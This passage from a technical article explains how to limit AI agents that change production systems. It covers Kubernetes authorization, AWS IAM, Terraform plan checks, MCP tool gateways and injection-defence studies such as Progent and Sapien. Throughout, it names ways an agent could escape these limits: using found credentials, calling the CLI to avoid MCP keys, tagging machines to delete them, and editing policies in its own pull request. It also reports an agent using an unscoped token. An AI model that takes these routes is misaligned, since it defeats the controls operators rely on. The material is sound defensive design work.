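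```

A request for objects in `test` or `dev` that belong to `team-1` or `team-2` passes, because all four combinations satisfy the rule. If the user asks for `team-2` and `team-3` instead, a `team-3` object in `dev` would violate the rule, so the server refuses the whole request. Checking each combination works for short lists but not for a selector such as `owner != "team-1"`, which matches infinitely many possible values. A solver can handle both cases. The method doesn't depend on which objects are stored, but it works only for labels and for fields that selectors can use, and it would need a separate proposal.

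Conditional authorization might later extend to impersonation too. Under constrained impersonation, an administrator cannot let `fixer` patch Deployments only as Jane and create Secrets only as Omar. With conditions, the authorizer could let `fixer` impersonate each user for particular requests. Käldström also describes a rule that lets an agent impersonate a user only if it adds a group with the agent's own name to the request. This would help because `fixer-replicas` does not apply when `fixer` acts as Jane, but a rule could match the group instead of the username.

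Like an admission policy, a condition sees one write at a time, so it cannot stop a quick series of small steps.

RBAC will not return conditions, so until Kubernetes has a built-in authorizer that does, an administrator has to run an external one and add it to the API server's configuration file. Customers of managed Kubernetes services would depend on their provider for this. An external authorizer also brings back the choice between failing open and failing closed. If the authorizer stops responding during an outage, `fixer` loses the permissions the authorizer provides or, if the shop uses it for Deny conditions in front of RBAC, may lose the limits those conditions set.

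Most clusters would gain little from accepting this. Käldström told SIG Auth in September 2025 that RBAC is "probably the best option for 90% of the use-cases" and that his proposal would not replace it. The figure is an estimate, but the shop's case supports the advice. The role `checkout-scale` already keeps `fixer` away from images, Secrets and other accounts, so only the limits on the number itself need more than RBAC.

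### From v1.36 to v1.37 and beyond

The proposal dates from 5 November 2025, and an earlier version of its page gives v1.36 as the target for a first alpha release. At the KubeCon conference in March 2026, *SIG Auth* (Láznička and Käldström, 2026) still listed it under v1.36, with the design merged and the code in review. The target then moved to v1.37.

*Last Week in Kubernetes Development* (LWKD, 2026) reported that the first part of the code merged in the week ending 10 May 2026. It only prepared for the feature, by renaming an interface throughout the Kubernetes code so that later parts could distinguish callers that can handle conditions from those that need a plain yes or no.

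Kubernetes v1.37, released on 26 August 2026, appears not to include conditional authorization. The release announcement does not mention it, but the announcement does not describe all 27 features that entered alpha. Four weeks before the release, Kononovich (2026), in *Kubernetes 1.37*, set out to cover every feature new to alpha and listed 22, without this one. Jimenez Cerrada (2026), in *Kubernetes 1.37*, identified 19 security-related changes on release day, and conditional authorization was not among them. The draft documentation labels the feature as alpha in v1.37, but it was last changed in March, before any of the code had merged.

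This evidence doesn't prove that the code is absent from v1.37 or show whether v1.38 includes it. An administrator can check a given version for the feature gate `ConditionalAuthorization`, which turns the feature on. Even where the feature exists, it is off by default while in alpha, and its format may change. The draft documentation and the proposal already use different field names for the conditions in a response. An agent that changes production systems today still needs a narrow role and a separate admission policy.

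## Cloud accounts and Terraform plans: the same layers outside Kubernetes

AWS already lets administrators do part of what Käldström proposes for Kubernetes, because one AWS rule can both grant a permission and limit the values in a request. But the rule can test only the values that AWS exposes to it, which exclude many important fields. Companies can check the rest earlier, in the list of changes that HashiCorp's tool Terraform computes before it makes any of them.

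Suppose the shop keeps its payment database and some virtual machines in an AWS account, and a language-model agent called `builder` manages them.

### Permissions that intersect

AWS calls its permission system Identity and Access Management (IAM). A program usually acts through a role, an identity it takes on temporarily. An administrator gives the role permissions by attaching an identity policy, which consists of statements. Each statement has an effect (Allow or Deny), one or more actions such as `ec2:RunInstances` (start virtual machines), the resources it covers, and optional conditions. AWS refuses a request that no statement allows, and a matching Deny overrides every Allow.

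Two other kinds of policy can narrow the role but give it nothing new. A permissions boundary sets the most that a role can ever do, and a security team typically attaches it. A session policy applies to a single session, and the program that starts the session supplies it. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the session's permissions are the intersection of the identity policy and the session policy, and a boundary intersects with them in the same way. In this example, a dash means that the policy does not allow the action:

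| Action | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a machine | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Terminate a machine | Allows | Allows | – | Refused |
| Delete a stored file | Allows | – | Allows | Refused |
| Edit a role | – | Allows | Allows | Refused |

A company with several accounts can add service control policies, which limit the permissions anyone in an account can have. An AWS administrator can use such limits to protect against a colleague later giving `builder` too broad an identity policy. Kubernetes RBAC has no equivalent, because its roles can only add permissions.

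A boundary or session policy doesn't always block an action it leaves out. Some resources, such as storage buckets, can have their own policies, and AWS warns that an Allow in one of those can still succeed for some kinds of identity. An explicit Deny overrides that Allow, so the shop should use one for anything `builder` must never do.

For agents whose code the customer controls, AWS recommends starting a new session for each tool call, with a session policy that allows only what the tool needs. But the policy limits only that session. If the model has a shell in the same environment, it may be able to find the original credentials and start another session without the policy. A separate program should hold the original credentials and give the agent only the temporary credentials for the restricted session.

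### A policy for small, tagged machines

The shop wants `builder` to start small virtual machines, label them as its own with a tag, and terminate only those. This policy adapts several of the statements in AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API*:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
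      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
        "ec2:InstanceType": ["t3.micro", "t3.small"],
        "aws:RequestTag/managed-by": "builder"
      }}
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:ec2:*::image/ami-9e1670f7",
        "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:subnet/*",
        "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:network-interface/*",
        "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:security-group/*",
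        "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:volume/*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:CreateTags",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"ec2:CreateAction": "RunInstances"}}
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/managed-by": "builder"}}
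    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement contains both limits. The second is necessary because starting a machine also uses an image, a network and a disk, and AWS checks permission for each. This statement allows only one approved image. The third lets `builder` add tags only while starting a machine. Without that condition, the agent could put its own tag on any machine in the account and then terminate it, much as a compromised kubelet could once gain access to a Secret by labeling its own node.

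| Request from `builder` | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start a `t3.small` with the tag | Allowed | Meets both conditions |
| Start an `m5.large` with the tag | Refused | Type not on the list |
| Start a `t3.small` without the tag | Refused | The tag condition is false |
| Start 200 tagged `t3.small` machines | Allowed, up to the account's quota | The policy does not limit the number |
| Tag an existing mail server | Refused | `builder` may tag only machines it is starting |
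| Start a tagged `t3.small` with an administrator's role | Refused | Needs the permission `iam:PassRole` |

The last row is an advantage over Kubernetes, where anyone who can patch a Deployment can use every service account in the namespace. In AWS, giving a role to a new machine requires a separate permission, which this policy leaves out.

The untagged request fails because of how AWS treats missing values. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, if a request lacks the value being tested, a positive test such as `StringEquals` is false and a negated test such as `StringNotEquals` is true. An Allow with a positive test therefore safely grants nothing to such a request, but a Deny with a positive test fails to block it.

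Policies on tags also have exceptions. AWS checks a policy on the tags of a single firewall rule only if the request includes tags, and the same applies to requests for spot instances, which run on discounted spare capacity. In either case, an agent could get around a tagging requirement by sending no tags.

### Fields that a condition cannot reach

The policy can test the machine's type because AWS provides a condition key for it, `ec2:InstanceType`. Firewall rules are harder to restrict. In AWS, a security group is a set of firewall rules for one or more machines, and adding an inbound rule requires permission for the action `ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists keys for the group's identifier, tags, region and network, but none for the rule's address range, port or protocol. The shop can decide which security groups `builder`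 may change, but a policy that allows the agent to open a port to the office also allows it to open that port to the whole internet.

AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* gives more examples. A policy can require encryption for an uploaded file, but it cannot test the file's size or contents or limit a Lambda function's memory. AWS suggests detecting a bad firewall rule afterwards or running a program that reverts it, but either way the port is open for a while.

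IAM conditions fall between the two layers in Kubernetes, because they can test some values in a request but not any arbitrary field. If no condition key exists for a field, only AWS can add one, just as only Kubernetes' developers could split the kubelet's `nodes/proxy` permission.

Conditions have one clear advantage over admission control because they also apply to reads. AWS's example policy for the database service DynamoDB lets users read and write only the items whose key matches their username.

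### Telling an agent's requests from a person's

An agent on a developer's laptop often uses the developer's own role, as Kiro reportedly did at AWS. A boundary on that role would limit the developer too. In March 2026, AWS described two condition keys that separate the two kinds of request. They apply to calls through the MCP servers that AWS runs, which connect agents to AWS services. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for every such call, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server. An administrator can use them to let a developer delete files but deny the same deletion when it comes through an agent's tools:

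```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}}
}
```

AWS adds the keys itself, so a client cannot forge them. But an agent with a shell can avoid them by running the AWS command-line tool with the developer's credentials. The Deny then does not apply, because the request lacks the key. AWS acknowledges this and recommends narrower roles, or agents without a shell. For MCP servers that customers run themselves, AWS suggests session tags, which are labels that the server attaches when it starts a session. These have the same gap and also depend on the server's code setting them accurately.

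For a role that only the agent uses, an administrator can deny every call that does not come through a given MCP server. One of AWS's published examples probably does this by accident. It is meant to block calls to EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, from any MCP server except the one for EKS. But its Deny uses only `StringNotEquals` on the server's name, which is also true when the name is missing, so it would block people's direct calls too. A second AWS post includes a similar policy with an extra condition that avoids this. The stricter version would be a nuisance on a developer's role, but on an agent's role it stops the agent from bypassing the MCP server by making calls from the shell.

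Giving each agent its own identity is simpler. In early December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes it as a preview. Ordinary policies could then limit the agent no matter which tool it uses, but only if it cannot also access the developer's credentials on the same machine.

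### What a Terraform plan contains

Terraform works from configuration files that describe the infrastructure a company wants. The command `terraform plan` compares these files with what exists and computes the necessary changes, and `terraform apply` makes those changes. A policy can examine the plan before `terraform apply` runs.

Suppose someone asks `builder` to encrypt the payment database. The agent changes one line of the configuration, from `storage_encrypted = false` to `true`. Amazon's database service cannot encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform plans to replace it. Shortened, the entry in the plan looks like this:

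```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.payments",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": {
      "instance_class": "db.t3.medium",
      "storage_encrypted": false,
      "endpoint": "payments.example.rds.amazonaws.com:5432"
    },
    "after": {
      "instance_class": "db.t3.medium",
      "storage_encrypted": true
    },
    "after_unknown": {"endpoint": true},
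    "replace_paths": "storage_encrypted"
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
}
```

`before` and `after` correspond to `oldObject` and `object` in an admission policy. `actions`, which has no counterpart there, shows that a harmless-looking edit would delete the database with all its payments. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that a replacement appears as a deletion and a creation so that a program can find every deletion by searching for `delete`.

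### A policy on the plan

The shop can check the plan with Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine behind Gatekeeper, or with HashiCorp's own policy language, Sentinel. This OPA policy refuses to delete a database or to touch a firewall rule outside the shop's private address range:

```rego
package shop.plan

permitted_range := "10.0.0.0/8"
permitted_types := {
    "aws_instance",
    "aws_db_instance",
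    "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule",
}

changes contains rc if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    not rc.change.actions in {["no-op"], ["read"]}
}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in changes
    not rc.type in permitted_types
    msg := sprintf("%s: builder may not change this kind of resource", [rc.address])
}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in changes
    rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
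    "delete" in rc.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s: this would delete a database", [rc.address])
}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in changes
    rc.type == "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule"
    some side in ["before", "after"]
    rule := rc.change[side]
    rule != null
    not in_range(rule)
    msg := sprintf("%s: address range outside %s", [rc.address, permitted_range])
}

in_range(rule) if net.cidr_contains(permitted_range, rule.cidr_ipv4)
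```

The plan passes if `deny` is empty. The last `deny` rule tests the firewall rule before and after the change, so `builder` can't open the database to the internet (`0.0.0.0/0`) or delete the public rule that lets customers reach the website. The list of permitted types matters because Terraform has several ways to write a firewall rule. For example, a security group can contain its rules directly, and a policy that checked only separate rules would miss them.

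A plan check can also evaluate all the changes together, which neither IAM nor an admission policy can do. The policy in Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* scores the whole plan. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating an autoscaling group, which manages a set of servers, adds 10 points and deleting one adds 100. The policy approves plans that score less than 30 and do not change IAM. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails, although each creation would pass alone. An agent could still split the large plan into three small ones, so the shop would also have to limit how often `builder` may submit a plan.

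The tutorial's policy would need work before a company could rely on it. Resource types without a weight add nothing to the score, so a plan that deletes every database in the account scores zero. The IAM check looks for resources of type `aws_iam`, but Terraform's types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, so the check would probably never match anything. An agent could then give itself new permissions in a plan that the policy approves.

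### Values that are unknown until the change

Terraform cannot compute some values in advance. The new database has no network address until AWS creates it, so `after` omits the endpoint and `after_unknown` marks it as unknown. This is harmless for an endpoint, but a firewall rule's address range can also be unknown, for example when the rule allows traffic from a server that the same plan creates.

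The shop's policy rejects such a rule because `in_range` cannot succeed without a value. A policy that rejects only `0.0.0.0/0` would accept it. An agent could exploit that gap by passing the range through another resource whose value is known only after creation. The plan would then contain no forbidden range, but Terraform would open the port to everyone when it applied the plan.

Refusing unknown values blocks some legitimate plans. `builder` can usually avoid this by creating the server in one plan and the firewall rule in a second plan, once the address is known.

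### Making the check binding

A plan check applies only to changes that go through the pipeline, the program that runs Terraform, so `builder` must have no credentials that can change the account directly. It can have a read-only role for diagnosis, while the pipeline has a broader role. If the agent found the pipeline's credentials, as the PocketOS agent found Railway's unscoped token, it could call AWS without producing a plan.

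The pipeline also has to apply the same plan that it checked:

```bash
terraform plan -out=plan.bin
terraform show -json plan.bin > plan.json
opa exec --decision shop/plan/deny --bundle policy/ plan.json
terraform apply plan.bin
```

It has to stop if the third command returns anything but an empty list. If the last command left out `plan.bin`, Terraform would compute a new plan, which could differ from the approved one if `builder` had edited the configuration in the meantime. The agent must not be able to replace `plan.bin` either.

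Another gap is that Terraform can run programs. A provisioner is a command in the configuration that runs when Terraform creates or deletes a resource. It appears in the plan's copy of the configuration but not in the list of changes, so the shop's policy would not catch it. A data source called `external` can run a program during planning, before there is a plan for any policy to check. The pipeline should therefore reject configurations that contain either one before planning, and it should plan with read-only credentials.

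Moving a policy between systems can also disable it. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, can run OPA policies and treats an empty result as a pass, according to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*. But it puts the plan under `input.plan`, alongside other data about the run. The shop's policy reads `input.resource_changes`, so in HCP Terraform it would find no changes and approve every plan. Testing the policy with a plan it should refuse would reveal the mistake.

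The pipeline's own role can stop some of what the check misses. In the table, the role has no permission to delete databases but may edit security groups:

| Attempted change | Pipeline role's permissions | Plan check |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the database through the pipeline | Refuse | Refuses |
| Open the database port to the internet through the pipeline | Allow | Refuses |
| Delete the database with stolen pipeline credentials | Refuse | Does not run |
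| Open the port with stolen pipeline credentials | Allow | Does not run |

In the first case, it is better for the plan check to refuse the deletion, because Terraform has not changed anything yet. If only AWS refused it, Terraform might already have made some of the other changes. In the last case, nothing prevents the change, so the shop needs AWS to detect it afterward.

### Changes through a reviewed repository

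In GitOps, a team keeps the desired state of its systems in a repository, and a controller continuously makes the systems match it. An agent proposes a change as a pull request, and the controller applies it after someone merges it into the main branch. This is the same pattern as the Terraform pipeline. The right to open a pull request is the coarse permission, review checks the contents of the change, and the controller has the credentials that the agent lacks.

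The pipeline should show reviewers the computed plan next to the edit, because the edited text alone can hide a change's effects. For example, changing `storage_encrypted = false` to `true` looks like an improvement, and a reviewer in a hurry would probably approve it. The pipeline should also reject the worst changes automatically. People can then concentrate on unusual changes while the pipeline merges routine ones without them, which also makes the method more practical for repairs at night.

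If the policies and the pipeline's instructions are in the same repository as the configuration, `builder` can weaken a check in the same pull request that violates it. The shop should keep the policies and instructions in a separate repository that `builder` cannot write to, and `builder` must not be able to approve or merge its own pull requests.

GitOps also changes how the limits in a Kubernetes cluster work, because the GitOps controller writes the repository's changes to the API server. The `fixer-replicas` policy would therefore skip a change that `fixer` proposed through the repository, and the shop would have to check the pull request or extend the policy to the controller. If `fixer` still scales `checkout` directly from 6 replicas to 8 but the repository specifies 6, the controller may set the count back to 6 while customers are still waiting. The shop can avoid this by leaving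 the replica count out of the repository and letting `fixer` control it under the existing field rules.

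## Checking an agent's tool calls before they reach the system

A Terraform pipeline can reject a plan before AWS receives any requests. An operator can check a language-model agent's individual actions just as early, because the agent usually calls a tool, and the program behind the tool writes and sends the API request.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), programs called MCP servers describe the tools they offer, and agents call those tools. Each call contains a tool's name and its arguments, so if `fixer` wanted 8 replicas, it might send this:

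```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "k8s_scale",
    "arguments": {"namespace": "shop", "deployment": "checkout", "replicas": 8}
  }
}
```

A tool gateway is a service between the agent and the MCP servers. It allows each call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway also identifies the agent and the user, limits how often the agent may call a tool, and logs every decision. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's description. If a description changes after approval, the gateway blocks the server that provides the tool, because the model reads the description and an attacker could have added instructions to it.

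### A policy for reads, pull requests and scaling

Podala Narasimha includes a gateway policy for Open Policy Agent. For each call, the policy returns whether the gateway may forward it and whether a person must approve it first. If no rule covers a call, the call fails.

The policy allows the agent four read tools in its assigned namespaces and pull requests in its assigned repositories. It classes three tools as disruptive: scaling an application, restarting it, and cordoning a machine, which stops Kubernetes from placing new Pods there. One rule lets the gateway forward any of these three calls after a person approves it, if the call specifies one of the agent's namespaces, that namespace's name begins with `prod-`, and a separate list called `deny` is empty.

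The `deny` list contains an entry if the call would scale an application to zero or names a namespace outside the agent's own. Suppose an agent may work in `prod-payments` and `dev-payments`:

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read logs in `prod-payments` | Allowed |
| Read logs in another team's namespace | Refused |
| Open a pull request in an assigned repository | Allowed |
| Scale to 8 in `prod-payments` | Held for approval |
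| Scale to 0 in `prod-payments` | Refused |
| Scale to 8 in `dev-payments` | Refused, because no rule covers it |
| Cordon a machine | Probably refused, because machines have no namespace |

Refusing to scale in `dev-payments` is probably an oversight, since elsewhere in the paper agents may make such changes in development without approval. The mistake is safe, but it would be unsafe to make an obvious correction and allow disruptive tools without approval in every namespace whose name doesn't begin with `prod-`. The payment page's namespace is called `shop`, so `fixer` could then restart the page without approval. Listing the development namespaces would be safer.

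The arguments also do not always show what a call will do. The policy checks the `namespace` argument of a metrics query but not the query itself, which could request another team's data. It also allows calls to the object-reading tool but does not check whether the object is a Secret. The design relies on the MCP server's own RBAC role to prevent the agent from reading Secrets.

### What each checkpoint can see

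| Information | Tool gateway | API server |
|---|---|---|
| The person or alert behind the request | Yes, if the agent's session carries it | Only through impersonation |
| Earlier calls in the session | Yes, if the gateway records them | No |
| The stored Deployment and its current replica count | Only if the gateway fetches them | Yes |
| The final object after mutating modules | No | Yes |
| Calls to other systems, such as a code repository | Yes | No |
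| Requests that bypass the tools | No | Yes |

The shop could therefore write gateway rules that an admission policy cannot express. For example, a rule could let `fixer` scale `checkout` only while an alert about `checkout` is open, and at most twice an hour. The API server receives only the resulting request, normally under the MCP server's identity.

The gateway's rules don't apply if the agent finds a token and calls the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did. Podala Narasimha blocks the agent's network route to the API server, but this helps only while the network rule is correct and nobody uses the token from another machine.

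Some rules should be enforced at both the gateway and the API server. The gateway can reject a request to scale to zero before anyone spends time on an approval request, and the API server can reject it even when the call never passed through the gateway. Other rules fit only one of them. A rule that the replica count can at most double or halve depends on the current count in the stored Deployment, so it belongs at the API server, while an hourly limit belongs at the gateway.

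When the gateway and the admission policy each hold a copy of a rule, someone may update only one. Suppose the shop lowers the maximum from 20 replicas to 10 but changes only the gateway. The gateway limits ordinary calls to 10, so nobody notices that a request bypassing it can still set 20. The opposite mistake is easier to find, because if the shop changes only the admission policy, an engineer may approve 15 replicas and then see the API server reject them.

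Podala Narasimha lists policy drift among the remaining risks and says administrators must test the policies for consistency. The shop could generate both limits from one file and run its test suite twice, once through the gateway and once directly against the API server.

### Tool names or argument values

A Kubernetes project is developing a standard object for gateway permissions. In Kubernetes' *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking*, an agent may list an MCP server's tools by default but may not call any of them until an XAccessPolicy allows it. The central part of a policy for `fixer` would be:

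```yaml
authorization:
  type: Inline
  mcp:
    methods:
    - name: tools/call
      params: ["k8s_scale"]
```

In the current prototype, the gateway compares the entries in `params` only with the `name` inside the request, which for a tool call is the name of the tool. Despite its name, the field therefore does not limit argument values. The policy above permits `k8s_scale` as a whole, whether the agent requests 8 replicas or 0. To restrict the arguments, an administrator can delegate the decision to an external service, which could check them, or offer the agent a narrower tool that accepts only 2 to 20 replicas. The project calls the interface provisional and warns against using it in production.

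AWS sells a gateway that does check arguments. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced it in March for AgentCore, the company's platform for running agents. Administrators write the rules in Cedar, or in ordinary language that the service converts to Cedar. For each call, AWS turns the user's identity into the principal, the tool's name into the action and the arguments into the context. A rule can then combine all of them, as in this condition from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which applies to a refund tool:

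```text
principal.getTag("username") == "John" && context.input.amount < 500
```

AWS's stated requirement allows refunds of $500 or less, but this condition rejects a refund of exactly $500. The error is harmless here, but it shows why an administrator should test a policy with values at its limits, especially after a model has translated the policy from natural language.

AgentCore's rules can read only the call's inputs and the user's attributes, according to AWS's *policy schema constraints*. They can therefore cap a single refund but not the day's total, so an agent could pay out $4,990 in ten refunds of $499. They also apply only to traffic through AgentCore's own gateways, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

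### Seven layers and no measurements

The tool gateway is one of seven layers in Podala Narasimha's framework:

| Layer | Main control |
|---|---|
| Identity | A separate account for each agent and each class of tool server |
| Authorization and admission | RBAC roles and field rules |
| Execution isolation | Code that the agent writes runs behind a separate kernel |
| Network | Agents can reach only name lookup, the gateway and the model |
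| Tool mediation | The gateway |
| Data and secrets | Passwords and keys stay with the tool servers, outside the model's context |
| Runtime detection | Monitors that can kill a suspicious process, and a way to disable the agent |

A further set of governance controls covers approval, spending limits and circuit breakers, which stop an agent after repeated failed repairs.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attack success, delay or cost. The paper's table of which layers address which threats is the author's own assessment. The paper proposes four tests. The first would plant malicious instructions in logs, tickets and tool descriptions, and measure how often attacks and legitimate tasks succeed with no controls, with each layer alone, and with all layers together. The second would disable the upper layers to see whether a lower one stops the harmful action by itself. The third would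 measure the added delay, and the fourth would measure how many approvals people have to give and how long those approvals take.

Disabling the gateway would be a particularly useful test because it would probably show that the paper's admission policy does not match the tool servers' accounts. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence for checking tool calls has to come from other systems.

### Progent and policies written by a model

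*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of limits on tool arguments. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions. After a refusal, depending on the rule, the agent stops, a person decides, or the agent receives an explanation and tries something else. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and a call is refused if no rule allows it. For example, a rule for `fixer` could allow `k8s_scale` when the namespace is `shop` and the number of replicas is between 2 and 20.

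The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, messages, travel and office work while reading text that may contain an attacker's instructions. People wrote general rules that allowed common read-only tools, and a model wrote rules for each task. In one version the model could also update them as the agent learned more. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agent in every row of this table:

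| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% |
| Progent, rules by GPT-4o, no updates | 70.1% | 57.2% | 3.8% |
| Progent, rules and updates by GPT-4o | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |
| Progent, rules and updates by GPT-4o mini | 62.9% | 52.8% | 8.1% |

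The list of permitted tools did worse than Progent with GPT-4o both at stopping attacks and at letting agents finish tasks when there was no attack. A bank transfer may be legitimate or fraudulent depending on the recipient, so a check on tool names alone must block both or allow both.

Rule updates helped when a strong model wrote them, but made results worse when the model was weak. With GPT-4o mini, updates raised the share of successful attacks from 3.2% to 8.1%. With Meta's Llama 3.3, successful attacks on the banking agent rose from 2.1% to 31.9%. To update the rules, the model must read the tools' output, including any instructions an attacker has planted there. When the researchers wrote attacks aimed at the updates, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 2.2% to at most 4.0% overall, but from 2.8% to 12.5% for the banking agent.

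On a second benchmark, ASB, model-written rules reduced successful attacks from 70.4% to 7.4%, while hand-written rules that allowed only trusted tools reduced them to zero. The people who wrote rules had the advantage of knowing which tools to trust. Most of the model's failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

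A later version of Progent uses an SMT solver to compare each updated policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the system accepts the new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). An update that would allow any new call needs the user's approval. This prevents planted text from widening the agent's permissions unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the user approves every request.

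These models are old, and newer ones resist injection better, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's agents. The comparison between names and arguments probably still holds, because it depends on what a rule can express. Checking calls took about 0.002 seconds per task, while the model's updates took 7.2 seconds.

### Experiments from 2026

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, went further and made the rules depend on earlier calls. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but nothing an attacker could have planted, and writes a policy for the whole task. The policy is a pattern of permitted calls in order. For `fixer`, one could be:

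```text
k8s_get* . k8s_scale(namespace="shop", replicas=PREDICATE(in_range)) . k8s_get*
```

The agent may read any number of times, scale once, and read again to check the result. It therefore could not scale from 6 replicas to 12 and then to 20 within one task, although `fixer-replicas` allows this. A policy can also require a payment to match a transaction the agent has just looked up. But each task gets a new policy, so an agent that reacts to a stream of alerts would still need an hourly limit.

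The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would complete the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it. These percentages are not comparable with Progent's, because Progent's less strict test counted only attacks that succeeded against a particular model. The Sapien test also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the check.

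In a larger test limited to payments, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested 14 current models by replaying 4,371 attacks that people had written for a prize competition. Where the rules permitted only listed recipients, the models sent money to someone else in 140 of 76,842 trials without a check on each payment call, and in none of 69,297 trials with one.

Uchibeke's company makes the tested system. The zero result mainly shows that the software worked, because a program that compares recipients with a list should never let an unlisted one through. The models' own failure rate, about 1 in 550, is more informative. Two of the 790 attack sessions produced half of those failures. The check did not block payments in general, since 25,370 trials with it still included a successful payment, but the experiment did not assess whether those payments were legitimate.

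*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), an earlier report on the same competition, gives a success rate of 74.6% under a permissive policy and no successes in 879 attempts under a restrictive one, but the restrictive policy permitted no payments at all. The report's measurement of delay is more useful. The median was 53 milliseconds per decision, which would hardly slow a repair agent.

Agents can choose tools with more privilege than a task needs even when they are not under attack, which is another reason to limit their tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models three standard tools and three with more privilege, all capable of doing the task, and measured how often the models chose a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily or switched to one too soon after a failure. *FORTIS* (2026) also found excessive choices across model families without any attack. A gateway should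 therefore refuse calls to broad tools that the task does not need, rather than rely on the agent to choose narrower ones.

### Approval for one exact call

An agent sometimes needs to make calls that are too risky to allow automatically. Under Podala Narasimha's scheme, an agent can change things freely in development, but changes in production need approval. When `fixer` asks to restart `checkout`, the gateway suspends the call and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments, and the result of a dry run. The approval covers only a hash of the tool and its arguments, and it expires. If the agent changes the arguments afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

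The hash does not cover the system's state. An engineer may approve 8 replicas when `checkout` has 6, and the call may arrive after a colleague has raised the count to 30. An argument can also refer to something that changes, such as an image tag that the release pipeline moves to another version, so the gateway should require an image's fixed digest instead of its tag. It should also accept each approval only once, or the agent could repeat the same restart until the approval expires.

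People also approve calls they do not understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Showing reviewers a dry run of the effect on the Deployment helps them more than showing the command.

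Frequent requests make people less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period. The reviewers may have approved more and commented less partly because they had learned which agents do good work. The study found no decline in the size of the agents' pull requests, but size is a poor measure of how much scrutiny a change needs.

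*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and compares a gateway that sends five questions a day with one that sends five hundred. Its results come from a model of fatigue, not from observing people, but the practical advice to send questions rarely is sound. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, cut permission prompts by 84%. This approach works only if the sandbox has the right boundaries.

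Field rules can reduce the number of approval requests in the same way. The shop already limits `fixer` to between 2 and 20 replicas, so the gateway can forward calls within that range without approval and require it only for restarts and other changes that have no safe range.

Users who turn on automatic approval may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of a coding agent turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting an agent requires someone to be watching it, but `fixer` does much of its work at night.

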